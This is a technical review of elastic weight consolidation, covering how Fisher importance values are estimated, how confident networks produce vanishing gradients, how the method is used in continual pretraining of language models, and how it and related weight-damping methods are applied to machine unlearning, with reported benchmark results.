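The table gives van de Ven's results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, split into five tasks. Each accuracy is an average over 30 runs.

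| Version | Final accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.9% | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 |
| Sampled | 83.8% | 817 |
| Empirical | 83.3% | 817 |
| Batched, 128 per batch | 83.4% | 667 |
| No EWC | 69.5% | 627 |

The standard error on each EWC figure is about 0.7 points, so the exact version's lead is suggestive but not large. The effect on $\lambda$ is clearer. On split MNIST, every version reached about 99%, but the batched version needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. Anyone who copies $\lambda$ from a paper that used a different version may end up with almost no penalty, or one that is far too strong. Van de Ven recommends using the exact formula on fewer examples when computing time is limited, and the 500-example row supports that advice.

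### Confident networks have vanishing gradients

A network that has learned its old task well can make its own most important weights look unimportant. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, traced this to the last layer of a classifier. That layer computes a score $z_k$, called a logit, for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Let $y_k$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Differentiating the loss gives

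$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k.$$

A weight in the last layer multiplies the activity $h_j$ of some unit $j$ and adds the result to $z_k$, the logit for class $k$. Its empirical Fisher value is therefore the average of $(p_k-y_k)^2\,h_j^2$. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, $(p_k-y_k)^2$ is 0.0001 for that class. At 0.999, it is 0.000001. The wrong classes have probabilities near zero, so their weights get tiny values as well. Earlier layers receive their gradients through the last one, so their values shrink too. Developers usually train a network until it is confident, so EWC usually measures importance when the gradients it relies on are close to zero.

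The exact Fisher has the same fault in a milder form. Averaging $(p_k-y_k)^2$ over the network's own probabilities gives $p_k(1-p_k)$, which is about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. A larger $\lambda$ could offset this shrinkage if it were the same for every example, but it cannot restore the balance between examples the network predicts with high confidence and those it predicts with low confidence.

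The fault also turned up outside image classification. In *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026), the EWC penalty was only about one ten-thousandth of the ordinary loss when the researchers computed the Fisher values after training had converged, so they instead computed them at the tenth pass through the data, while the gradients were still sizeable.

Liu and Chang propose flipping the sign of every logit, but only while computing importance. With ten classes, a logit of 8 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, the factor $(p_k-y_k)^2$ for the correct class is normally about 0.000009. Flipping the signs leaves the correct class with almost no probability, which raises its factor to nearly 1. The factor for each wrong class is only about 0.012, because nine classes share the remaining probability. The method is less selective when there are fewer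 classes, and with only two, the wrong class receives all the probability and gets the same importance as the right one. The result is also no longer the curvature of the old loss, so EWC's Bayesian derivation does not support the method, and its justification has to come from experiments.

Those experiments show large gains. On a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, a network learned 50 classes first and the rest in ten groups of five. Its final accuracy was 5.8% with EWC and 58.9% with flipped logits. The large first task helps any method that keeps the weights nearly fixed, since a network that retained only its first 50 classes could score up to 50%. With 20 equal groups, the figures were 5.3% and 17.2%. Liu and Chang also ran these tests in PyCIL, so the batched formula may have lowered plain EWC's scores. Even so, the gains count against de Haan and colleagues' view that better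 importance estimates do not help in class-incremental learning.

In another test, a model that handles both images and text learned four tasks in turn. With EWC, the model ended up losing 90.7% of what it had gained on the second task, judging statements about pairs of photographs. With flipped logits it lost 27.5%, and accuracy on the newest task was almost the same under both methods.

### EWC as a constraint on old examples

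Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, explains the same fault more generally. The paper derives the penalty from the requirement that new training leave the loss on each old example unchanged. If the weights move by a small amount $d$, the loss on example $n$ changes by about $g_n\cdot d$, where $g_n$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights. Penalising the average of $(g_n\cdot d)^2$ gives exactly the EWC penalty with a full empirical Fisher matrix, without any argument about curvature.

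The derivation also shows that EWC weights each example's contribution by $s_n$, the squared length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. For a classifier, $s_n$ is the sum of $(p_k-y_k)^2$ over the classes. Examples that the network fits well therefore contribute very little, even though later training can still ruin its performance on them, and examples with wrong labels contribute a great deal. When Wiest flipped 5% of the labels in a small two-class problem, the flipped examples accounted for 78% of the total importance.

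The repair is to divide by $s_n$. The importance of weight $i$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{g_{n,i}^{2}}{s_n+\tau},$$

where $N$ is the number of old examples and $\tau$ is a small constant that avoids division by zero. In geometric terms, the new penalty measures how far each old output moves away from the set of outputs with the same loss, instead of how much the loss changes. It works for any differentiable loss, while flipped logits apply only to classification. In the test with 5% flipped labels, the bad examples' share of the importance fell to 5.4%. When 25% of the training labels in CIFAR-100, a 100-class photograph collection, were wrong, final accuracy was 27.7% with EWC, 46.0% with flipped logits and 53.2% with the new formula.

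The gain on ordinary data was modest. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, rose from 64.2% to 66.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.1 points for the difference. Wiest fixed the range of settings in advance and chose among them on separate validation data, so this result is more trustworthy than a comparison of best scores. In a looser comparison on the same dataset, flipped logits scored 56.9% and plain EWC scored 59.8%. The very large improvements that Liu and Chang found may therefore depend on the setting. The new formula also keeps one fixed importance matrix per task, so it does not correct curvature estimates that go out of date.

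### Other measures of importance

Two older methods keep EWC's quadratic penalty but score the weights differently. *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017) introduced synaptic intelligence, which adds up how much each weight's movements reduced the loss throughout training, then divides by the square of the total distance the weight moved. This avoids relying on gradients at the end of training. Memory aware synapses instead measures how strongly each weight affects the size of the network's output. *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) emphasises that this needs no labels, so a developer can update the scores on whatever data the network processes in use. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) points out that both methods store less about old tasks than the original EWC, which keeps a separate penalty for each one. *Unifying Regularisation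 Methods for Continual Learning* (2020) relates both to the Fisher information, which makes them less distinct than they look. Liu and Chang found that memory aware synapses avoids vanishing gradients but protects weights needlessly, because a large negative logit gets a high score even though it barely affects the probabilities. It usually beat EWC in their tests but did much worse in Wiest's ImageNet-R test, with 46.0% against EWC's 64.2%. Synaptic intelligence was mostly no better than EWC in Liu and Chang's comparison.

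### Cheaper and richer estimates

Computing Fisher values takes extra time and requires the old data. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, avoided both by reusing numbers that training had already produced. Adam, the most common algorithm for updating weights, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient. This average resembles the batched Fisher but also includes gradients from earlier steps, when the weights were different. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, EWC scored 75.3% with Adam's averages and 76.0% with ordinary Fisher values. The averages took less than a second to prepare, while the Fisher values took about 20 minutes to compute. The averages are on a different scale, and the score dropped to 61.5% when $\lambda$ was not adjusted. Outsiders can rarely use this method, because developers who publish a model's weights do not usually publish Adam's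 averages.

Wang and colleagues went in the other direction and looked for a better matrix at the same cost. In a diffusion model, the gradients for different images point in nearly the same direction when the images are very noisy. The whole Fisher matrix is then close to $c\,\mu\mu^\top$, where $\mu$ is the average gradient and $c$ is a number. Such a matrix has rank 1, meaning that a single vector determines it up to scale. The penalty becomes

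$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,c\,\bigl(\mu\cdot(\theta-\theta^*)\bigr)^2,$$

which takes no more memory than a diagonal but includes interactions between all the weights.

Wang and colleagues tested the rank-1 version of EWC on ImageNet, split into 20 tasks of 50 classes, with and without a form of replay in which the new model learns to imitate the old one on images the old one generated. They measured forgetting as the rise in a standard image-quality error after later tasks. Forgetting was 46.2 with replay alone, 25.8 with replay and diagonal EWC, and 15.2 with replay and the rank-1 version. Without replay, the rank-1 version forgot more than the diagonal one, 41.3 against 34.2. They attribute this to the tasks having no good solution in common, so that even an accurate penalty can only hinder learning. In their account, a better Fisher estimate helps once replay has brought the solutions closer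 together.

### Large language models and missing data

EWC needs examples of the old task, but companies that release language models seldom release the training data. In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) trained all the weights of Google's 2-billion-weight Gemma2 on Lithuanian web text. In place of the original training data, they used MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, to compute the Fisher values that determine which weights to protect.

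Without EWC, the model's performance dropped markedly. With it, the model did better on all seven English benchmarks and on five of the seven Lithuanian versions. The best strength for the EWC penalty, $\lambda$, varied by ability. The model kept its ability in school mathematics only when $\lambda$ exceeded about $10^6$, and above $10^{11}$ the model hardly changed. MMLU was one of the seven benchmarks, but EWC also protected performance on the other six. Šliogeris and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical justification for using MMLU as the substitute, and they did not compare EWC with other methods.

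Other comparisons are less favourable. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), EWC reduced forgetting but severely impaired new learning, and careful selection of the training text did better on both counts. Wiest trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, on three language tasks in every possible order. The average final score was 57.0% with or without EWC and 56.9% with the improved formula, compared with 63.9% when the model was trained on all three tasks together.

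Large models also make EWC harder to store, because it keeps an old value and an importance score for every weight. Developers often fine-tune these models with LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrix and learns a small correction to it, the product $AB$ of two thin matrices. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) applies the EWC penalty to the entries of $AB$. All tasks share one correction, so memory use stays constant as tasks accumulate.

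A language model can also generate its own substitute data. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) describes prompting a model with only the start-of-text marker, so that it writes samples of its typical output. The researchers mixed these samples into the fine-tuning data, which keeps the new model's predictions close to the old one's without importance scores. A developer could also compute Fisher values on such samples.

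Substitute data is hardest to choose when the aim is to forget. *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) has no retain set and estimates the Fisher values from the forget set. Gradients on those examples show which weights the target behaviour depends on, but the network's other behaviours may depend on different weights.

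## Using elastic weight consolidation to forget

EWC comes from using Bayes' rule to add a task to a network that has already learned another. Applying the rule in reverse removes data, and gives a training objective that makes the unwanted data less probable while the EWC penalty keeps the weights near their old values.

### The derivation in reverse

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be all the training data and $C$ the part to forget. If the examples are independent once the weights are known, then $p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)=p(\mathcal{D}\setminus C\mid\theta)\,p(C\mid\theta)$. Dividing the posterior by the last factor removes the contribution of $C$:

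$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}\setminus C)\;\propto\;\frac{p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})}{p(C\mid\theta)}.$$

The left side is the posterior for a model that never saw $C$, the Bayesian counterpart of the retrained model. The right side needs only the existing posterior and the forget set. Taking minus the logarithm, and replacing the existing posterior with EWC's Gaussian, gives a loss to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\log p(C\mid\theta)+\frac{N}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_i)^2.$$

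$\theta^*$ stands for the trained weights, $N$ for the number of training examples and $F_i$ for the Fisher value of weight $i$ over all of $\mathcal{D}$. Ordinary EWC has a minus sign in front of the first term because the aim is to make the new data more probable.

The subtraction works in this example of a network with one weight. If the loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$ on the retained data and $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$ on the forget set, training on both leaves the weight at 1.5, where the total curvature is 2. The unlearning loss is then $(\theta-1.5)^2-\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$, which is lowest at 0, the same weight that training on the retained data alone would give.

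The answer is exact only because both losses are quadratic. In a real network the Gaussian is an approximation, and $\log p(C\mid\theta)$ has no lower limit, so training can keep making $C$ less probable indefinitely. The penalty counteracts this only for weights with positive Fisher values.

Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, had already described unlearning as a trade-off between forgetting the erased data and keeping the posterior given the full data. *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) derives a similar objective and points out that a more accurate posterior for the full data should lead to better unlearning. Errors in EWC's importance estimates therefore also affect unlearning.

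### Deleting the examples behind a mistake

A classifier may make mistakes because some of its training examples were bad, such as mislabelled photographs. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, used EWC to find such examples and delete them.

To find them, the researchers trained the network on some of its mistakes, this time with the correct answers, under an ordinary EWC penalty. They then scored every training example $z$ by how much less probable it had become:

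$$r(z)=\log p(z\mid\theta^*)-\log p(z\mid\theta^*_{+}),$$

where $\theta^*_{+}$ stands for the weights after this extra training. A high score means that $z$ conflicts with the correct answers. The whole search takes one round of training, whereas an exact search would have to retrain the network without every possible subset of the data.

The experiments used 3,000 MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, with some labels swapped between similar classes, such as 1 and 7 or cats and dogs. Ranking examples by $r(z)$ found the wrong labels sooner than older influence functions did. Removing the highest-ranked examples and fine-tuning on the rest also corrected more mistakes, including ones the search had not used, without hurting accuracy elsewhere.

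When the researchers added random noise to images instead of swapping labels, the method selected few of the noisy images. This was correct, because removing all of them and retraining corrected hardly any mistakes. Many of the examples it did select were ambiguous, such as misshapen digits and close-up views of vehicles.

Tanno and colleagues deleted the 15% of examples with the highest scores by minimising the reversed EWC loss. They compared this with a Newton update, which removes the same examples in one step computed from the gradient and the Fisher matrix. They ran each method with many settings and plotted accuracy on the old mistakes against accuracy on the remaining images. On MNIST, EWC had a considerably better trade-off and came close to fine-tuning on the cleaned data, which served as the upper bound. On CIFAR-10, EWC's best accuracy on the old mistakes was 5% higher than the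 Newton update's, but its best accuracy on the remaining images was lower by less than 1%.

These experiments measured whether the mistakes went away, so they do not show whether the weights still encoded the deleted examples. Tanno and colleagues also stopped training early, based on accuracy on the known mistakes, so the penalty was not the only thing limiting the damage.

### Selective Amnesia

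Forgetting is harder in image generators, because the target is usually a whole concept and the original training data may be unavailable. Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, began with the reversed EWC loss and found two obstacles.

One problem was that the penalty did not protect the other concepts well enough. As training went on, the model became worse at generating the images it was supposed to remember.

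The other obstacle was that diffusion models and variational autoencoders (networks that generate images from a compressed code) cannot compute the exact log-probability of an image. Training instead raises a lower bound on it, called the evidence lower bound or ELBO. If the bound rises above the old log-probability, the log-probability must have risen too. But the bound can fall without the log-probability falling. When Heng and Soh lowered the bound for the digit 0 in a model trained on MNIST, the model still generated zeros, and its other digits deteriorated badly.

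They therefore trained the model to make different images more probable, instead of making the unwanted ones less probable. The developer picks a substitute distribution $q$, such as random noise, and trains the model to produce it whenever a user asks for the forgotten concept. Training now raises the bound, which is safe. Heng and Soh proved that if the original model reproduces its data exactly, a model trained to the optimum on the substitute gives the real images no higher log-probability on average than the original did. If the new model also fits the substitute exactly, the drop equals the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the real and substitute distributions. The theorem assumes training on the substitute alone, so it doesn't guarantee this result for the full method, which adds terms that pull the weights back.

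To protect the other concepts, they added generative replay. Before unlearning begins, the model generates images of the concepts it should keep, and training continues on those images alongside the substitute. Written as a loss, the full objective is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(x\mid\theta,c_f)\right]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_iF_i(\theta_i-\theta^*_i)^2-\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\log p(x\mid\theta,c_r)\right],$$

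where $c_f$ is the concept to forget, $c_r$ is a concept to keep, and the last average runs over the replayed images. In practice the ELBO stands in for each log-probability. The model's own samples also supply the Fisher values, so nobody needs the original dataset.

This objective no longer has the reversed sign. Selective Amnesia is ordinary EWC plus replay, with an unusual new task, such as generating noise when prompted for an airplane.

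The researchers tested that task on a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the quality of the nine remaining classes with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower when they are more alike. They also used a separate classifier to estimate the probability that images generated for the airplane class showed airplanes. For pure noise, this probability should ideally be 0.1, since there are ten classes.

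| Setting | FID of the other classes | Probability of "airplane" |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.67 | 0.979 |
| $\lambda=1$ | 19.3 | 0.700 |
| $\lambda=10$ | 9.08 | 0.156 |
| $\lambda=50$ | 8.41 | 0.142 |
| $\lambda=100$ | 8.33 | 0.235 |
| $\lambda=10$, no replay | 126 | 0.737 |

The EWC penalty helped, since raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 halved the FID. But with the same $\lambda$ and no replay, the FID was 126, so the penalty could not protect the other classes by itself. The images had also become slightly less varied, so the FID scores below the original model's are not a real improvement.

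The weakest penalty also gave worse forgetting, which is odd because it should have left the model freer to change. The classifier may be part of the reason, since it was trained on photographs and may be unreliable on noisy or damaged images.

### Celebrities, nudity and a banana

Heng and Soh then applied the method to Stable Diffusion, an open model that generates images from text. They trained it to draw an ordinary middle-aged man when prompted for Brad Pitt, and a middle-aged woman when prompted for Angelina Jolie. They generated 1,000 images for each name and ran a celebrity detector on the faces. The average probability the detector assigned to Pitt fell from 0.61 to 0.08, and the average for Jolie fell from 0.74 to 0.08.

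Two competing methods, SLD and ESD, brought these probabilities even lower, to between 0.005 and 0.034. SLD steers the model away from a concept during image generation, and ESD fine-tunes the model so that it avoids the concept without such steering. However, about a third of ESD's images contained no face, compared with about 5% for Selective Amnesia. Choosing the substitute therefore gave the developer useful control over what replaced the target.

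Nudity was harder to remove, because a prompt can produce it without mentioning it. The substitute was images of people wearing clothes. On 4,703 prompts from a standard test set, an automatic detector found 809 exposed body parts with the original model, 292 after Selective Amnesia, 204 with SLD and 133 with ESD. Many of the remaining failures came from prompts that mentioned an artist or a style associated with nudes.

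Forgetting also spread to similar concepts. After the model had forgotten Jolie, its pictures of Jennifer Aniston changed slightly, while those of Oprah Winfrey and Jackie Chan hardly changed. Heng and Soh could avoid this by training only the cross-attention layers, which connect the text to the image, but the forgetting then generalised less well to related prompts. With all layers trained, the model no longer drew Jolie when asked for Maleficent, a film character she played.

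Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) found much more collateral damage in an independent evaluation, *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, which tested seven methods on 33 concepts, including celebrities, artistic styles and cartoon characters. Selective Amnesia removed the targets fairly well, cutting the share of images that showed them from 65% to 17%, which ranked fourth of the seven. But it had the worst average rank across all the tests. Its FID on unrelated prompts was 26.5, compared with 13.2 for the original model and 16.2 for the next-worst method.

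Moon and colleagues also prompted each model to draw things closely related to the target. The original model drew them correctly 59% of the time, compared with 13% for the model treated with Selective Amnesia, the lowest score of the seven. After forgetting Pikachu, the yellow Pokémon character, that model drew a recognisable banana in 20% of attempts, down from 80%. ESD did equally badly on bananas, so the problem is not unique to EWC.

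Moon and colleagues reported that Selective Amnesia took over 476 GPU hours per concept, while none of the other methods took more than about two and a half. Heng and Soh had reported about 80 GPU hours and thought that better settings would reduce this to 12. Even at the lowest figure, Selective Amnesia needs a lot of computation, partly because computing a diffusion model's Fisher values requires gradients at many noise levels.

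### The minimum cost of forgetting

The banana example suggests that a concept can share weights with things the developer wants to keep. A short calculation shows how much this sharing affects EWC.

Suppose a developer wants to raise the loss on the forget set by $G$. For each weight $i$, let $g_i$ be the gradient of that loss, $F_i$ the curvature of the loss on the retained data, and $d_i$ the change in the weight. For small changes, the developer needs $\sum_i g_id_i=G$, and the loss on the retained data rises by $\tfrac12\sum_iF_id_i^2$.

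The least damaging update moves each weight in proportion to $g_i/F_i$, which is how much the move helps forgetting relative to how much it hurts the rest. Scaling the update to meet the requirement gives

$$d_i=\frac{G}{\sum_jg_j^2/F_j}\cdot\frac{g_i}{F_i},\qquad\text{minimum cost}=\frac{G^2}{2\sum_i g_i^2/F_i}.$$

Suppose two weights have $F=(10,\ 0.1)$, and let $G=10.1$. If the target depends equally on both, so that $g=(1,1)$, the best update is $(0.1,\ 10)$ and the penalty is 5.05. Nearly all the movement is in the second weight, which the retained abilities barely depend on. Following the plain gradient would move both weights by 5.05 and give a penalty of about 129, so using the importance values reduces the penalty by a factor of roughly 25.

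Now suppose the target depends only on the first weight, so that $g=(1,0)$. The best update is $(10.1,\ 0)$, which causes damage of 510. The plain gradient gives the same update, so using the importance values does not reduce the damage. An EWC penalty reduces the damage from forgetting only if the target uses weights that matter little to the rest of the network.

The penalties scale with $G^2$, so forgetting a tenth as much incurs a hundredth of the penalty, but the penalty for $g=(1,0)$ remains 101 times that for $g=(1,1)$. These are local estimates, because the gradient and curvature of a real network change as the weights move. If the network is confident about the target, for example, the gradient starts close to zero and grows as unlearning proceeds.

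Spare capacity can also lie in combinations of weights, which a diagonal Fisher matrix misses. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the general update, $F^{-1}g$, where $F$ is an approximation that includes interactions between weights in the same layer. A few such steps, or a single one on TOFU's invented authors, balanced forgetting and retention better than earlier methods. The steps also changed answers to ordinary instructions less than other methods generally did, although the researchers had not estimated $F$ from that kind of text.

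Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, forbid any movement along the directions to which the retained outputs are most sensitive, so forgetting can use only the flat directions that remain. On the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks, this kept retained performance close to that of a retrained model. In the example with $g=(1,0)$, however, forbidding changes to the first weight would make forgetting impossible.

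Researchers disagree about how often a target has spare weights. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that large networks have many flat directions. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, assumes that knowledge from pretraining is entangled with other useful knowledge. Under this assumption, an update of length $r$ lowers retained performance by at least $\tfrac12\mu r^2$, where $\mu$ is a positive constant, minus a possible gain that grows only in proportion to $r$. Forgetting that requires a long enough update would therefore reduce retained performance, whatever the update's direction.

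That study's experiments are consistent with the assumption but don't prove it. On both models tested, facts learned in fine-tuning were lost faster than facts from pretraining, averaged over eight unlearning methods. Tests such as TOFU, which rely on fine-tuned facts, may therefore underestimate how hard it is to forget knowledge from pretraining.

### Which data the Fisher values should come from

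The reversed derivation uses Fisher values for all the training data, while the minimum-cost formula uses those for the retained data only. Both are correct because they treat the forget set differently. The derivation subtracts the forget loss, including its curvature, from a penalty that includes the same curvature. The formula uses only the slope of the forget loss, so its penalty must also leave out the forget set's curvature.

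In the earlier one-weight example, the forget loss has a slope of $-1.5$ at the trained weight of 1.5, and the retained data has a curvature of 1. Dividing the slope by that curvature gives a step of $-1.5$, which moves the weight to the correct value, 0. Dividing by the full curvature, 2, would move it only halfway. Combining the whole forget loss with the retained curvature is worse, because the two quadratic terms cancel and the loss falls without limit as the weight decreases. The choice between retained and full curvature matters little when the forget set is a tiny part of the data, since the two sets of Fisher values are then almost the same.

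Using Fisher values from the forget set alone can concentrate the update on the wrong weights. If the forget set is a single example with gradient $g_i$ for weight $i$, the empirical Fisher value for that weight is $g_i^2$. The formula would then move each weight in proportion to $g_i/g_i^2=1/g_i$, so the weights that matter least to the target would move the most.

Developers who no longer have the retained data need another way to find its Fisher values. In *AIM*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) get them by subtraction for a model that has learned facts about people from photographs. At the end of fine-tuning, they save Fisher values summed over every person. When someone asks for deletion, the researchers use that person's photographs to compute their contribution and subtract it, which leaves the values for everyone else. They then update the part of the model that processes images, dividing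 the forgetting gradient by the remaining values.

When the researchers tried to delete 10% of the people from LLaVA, an open model with 7 billion weights, two simpler methods that trained only on the forget set drove every score on one benchmark to zero. AIM left accuracy about the remaining people almost unchanged, at 38.5% compared with 38.6% before. But accuracy about the targeted people fell only from 43.2% to 39.2%, so part of the stability came from forgetting very little. A second benchmark showed more forgetting and more damage, with exact recall falling from 91.7% to 38.3% for the targeted people and from 100% to 78.8% for the others.

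AIM works only if the developer saved the Fisher values during fine-tuning. It also leaves the language part of the model unchanged, so the model can still recall facts from a person's name alone.

In federated learning, many organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Shah, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *FIRM*, have each organisation compute Fisher values on its own data and send them to a central server with its proposed changes to the weights. Values from the organisations that want something forgotten determine how the server combines their changes. Values from those that want knowledge kept determine how far it shrinks the result. If the combined change to weight $i$ is $b_i$ and only one organisation's data needs protection, the final change is

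$$d_i=\frac{b_i}{1+\lambda F_i}.$$

An EWC penalty would give this result if the new task's loss were $\tfrac12\sum_i(d_i-b_i)^2$. The server sets $\lambda$ just high enough to keep the estimated damage, $\tfrac12\sum_iF_id_i^2$, within a chosen limit for each block of weights.

Shrinking an update weakens the forgetting, so it always protects other abilities to some extent. Shah and colleagues therefore compared versions with and without the budget at settings where they forgot about equally. They measured forgetting with WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, and general knowledge with the MMLU exam questions. In one pair with identical biology scores, the budget raised MMLU accuracy by 0.7 points. In another pair, where the version with the budget forgot slightly more, the gain was 1.7 points. The budget does protect general knowledge, but only slightly. In their main experiment, before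 they added the budget, reducing biology accuracy from 63% to 42% had lowered MMLU accuracy by about 6 points.

*Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* computes Fisher values from the forget set but still reports gains from EWC. The researchers made a network that recognises seven emotions forget 30 recordings by raising its loss on them, while also training it on slightly altered copies. Accuracy on the remaining data was 85% without the EWC penalty and 95% with it. With 100 recordings to forget, accuracy was 40% without the penalty and 59% with it, far below the 99.5% of a method that could use the remaining data.

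This is weaker evidence for forget-set Fisher values than it seems. The researchers used the inverse square root of the values. Taken literally, this would let the weights most important to the target move most freely, which is the opposite of ordinary EWC and avoids the problem with $1/g_i$. But they describe the penalty as holding more important weights more firmly, so it is unclear which rule produced the results. They also altered the copies by different amounts with and without EWC, which may explain some of the gain.

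The study also shows that unlearning can go much further than necessary. The researchers stopped unlearning once accuracy on the 30 recordings fell below chance (14%). A network fine-tuned without those recordings still recognised the emotions in them 96% of the time, because it had learned the same emotions from other recordings. Matching that network would have meant losing almost no accuracy on the 30 recordings, and would probably have done far less damage to everything else.

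## Damping, perturbing or subtracting selected weights

Unlearning with an EWC penalty still requires a round of training. Other methods change the weights directly, by adding noise, shrinking them or subtracting a difference measured beforehand. These methods are usually much faster, but they depend even more on choosing the right weights, because little or no training follows to repair a bad choice.

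### Noise scaled by the Fisher information

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, aimed for a strict version of the retrained-model standard, in which someone who can read every weight should learn no more about the forget set than they could from a network trained without it. The researchers worked out how much noise to add to each weight, because heavy noise on every weight would meet this standard but ruin the network.

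Suppose weight $i$ differs from its value in the retrained network by an unknown error with variance $\sigma^2$. Adding noise with variance $s_i^2$ to both networks makes them harder to tell apart, and a bound on the remaining difference is $\sigma^2/(2s_i^2)$. The noise also raises the loss on the retained data by about $\tfrac12F_is_i^2$, where $F_i$ is the weight's Fisher value on that data. The best noise level minimises

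$$\tfrac12F_is_i^2+\lambda\,\frac{\sigma^2}{2s_i^2},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much forgetting matters relative to accuracy. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\left(\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{F_i}\right)^{1/4}n_i,$$

where $n_i$ is a random draw from a standard bell curve. The forget set does not appear in this formula. Weights that only the forget set relied on have low Fisher values on the retained data, so they get the most noise. The fourth root keeps the differences moderate: a weight with a Fisher value 10,000 times smaller gets only 10 times as much noise.

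The full method also moves the weights towards their retrained values before adding noise. Golatkar and colleagues dropped this step for deep networks because the diagonal Fisher matrix was too inaccurate for it. The simplified method therefore works only if the original and retrained weights are close together. To help meet this condition, the researchers started from pretrained networks.

The table shows their error rates after a small network forgot one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. "Hiding" means deleting the class from the output layer and leaving every other weight unchanged.

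| Network | Test images | Forgotten class | Other training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained | 21.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Fisher noise | 23.7% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Hiding | 21.0% | 100% | 0% |

Hiding scores almost perfectly on error rates, although it leaves nearly all the network's knowledge of the class in place. The methods ranked differently in relearning tests. Networks treated with the simpler methods soon relearned the forgotten examples, while those treated with Fisher noise took longer, closer to the time needed by a network that has never seen them.

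Fisher noise did more damage when the target was 100 images from one class. The error on the remaining training images rose from 0% to 8.0%, and the test error was 19.8%, compared with 14.6% after retraining.

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, later tested this method by removing the class "rocket" from a network with 11 million weights, trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the other classes was 1.2%, about what guessing would give, compared with 72.8% after retraining. The procedure took eight hours, while retraining took half an hour.

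The noise may have been too strong for that network. But Kirkpatrick and colleagues' perturbation test suggests a problem with the method itself. Fisher noise most strongly changes the weights with the lowest Fisher values, and the test showed that networks can depend on weights whose Fisher values are zero.

### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Foster and colleagues proposed Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which changes far fewer weights. It selects weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the training data in general, and shrinks them towards zero.

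It computes two Fisher values for each weight: $F_i$ on all the training data and $F_{f,i}$ on the forget set. It then applies the rule

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\begin{cases}\beta_i\theta_i & \text{if } F_{f,i}>\alpha F_i\\ \theta_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{with }\beta_i=\min\left(\frac{\lambda F_i}{F_{f,i}},\,1\right).$$

The threshold $\alpha$ determines which weights change, and $\lambda$ affects how far they shrink. Because $F_i$ is computed from all the training data, instead of only the retained part, a developer can compute it once, delete the data and reuse the values for every later request.

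Here is an example with three weights, each with the value 0.80, and the settings $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=1$.

| Weight | $F_i$ | $F_{f,i}$ | Ratio | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 12.5 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 4 | 0.80 |

The third weight is the most important for the forget set, but SSD leaves it unchanged because it is also important for the rest of the data. With $\alpha=20$, the second weight would also keep its value. With $\alpha=3$, the third would shrink to 0.20, which would probably damage other abilities considerably.

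The shrinkage starts abruptly. At these settings, a weight with a ratio just below 10 does not change, while one just above 10 loses 90% of its value. Squaring the gradient also removes its sign, so SSD does not account for whether shrinking a weight will raise or lower the loss on the forget set. Zero is not necessarily close to the value that retraining would give. The method relies on the selected weights being so specialised that disabling them mostly affects the target.

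That worked well for whole classes. When Foster and colleagues removed the rocket class from the CIFAR-100 network, SSD changed 1.7% of the weights and took two minutes. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to zero. Accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.3% to 74.5%, still above the retrained network's 72.8%. The researchers then ran a membership inference attack, which uses a network's outputs to predict whether an image was in its training data. The attack labelled 93.4% of the rocket images as training data before SSD and 2.2% afterwards, compared with 1.0% for the retrained network.

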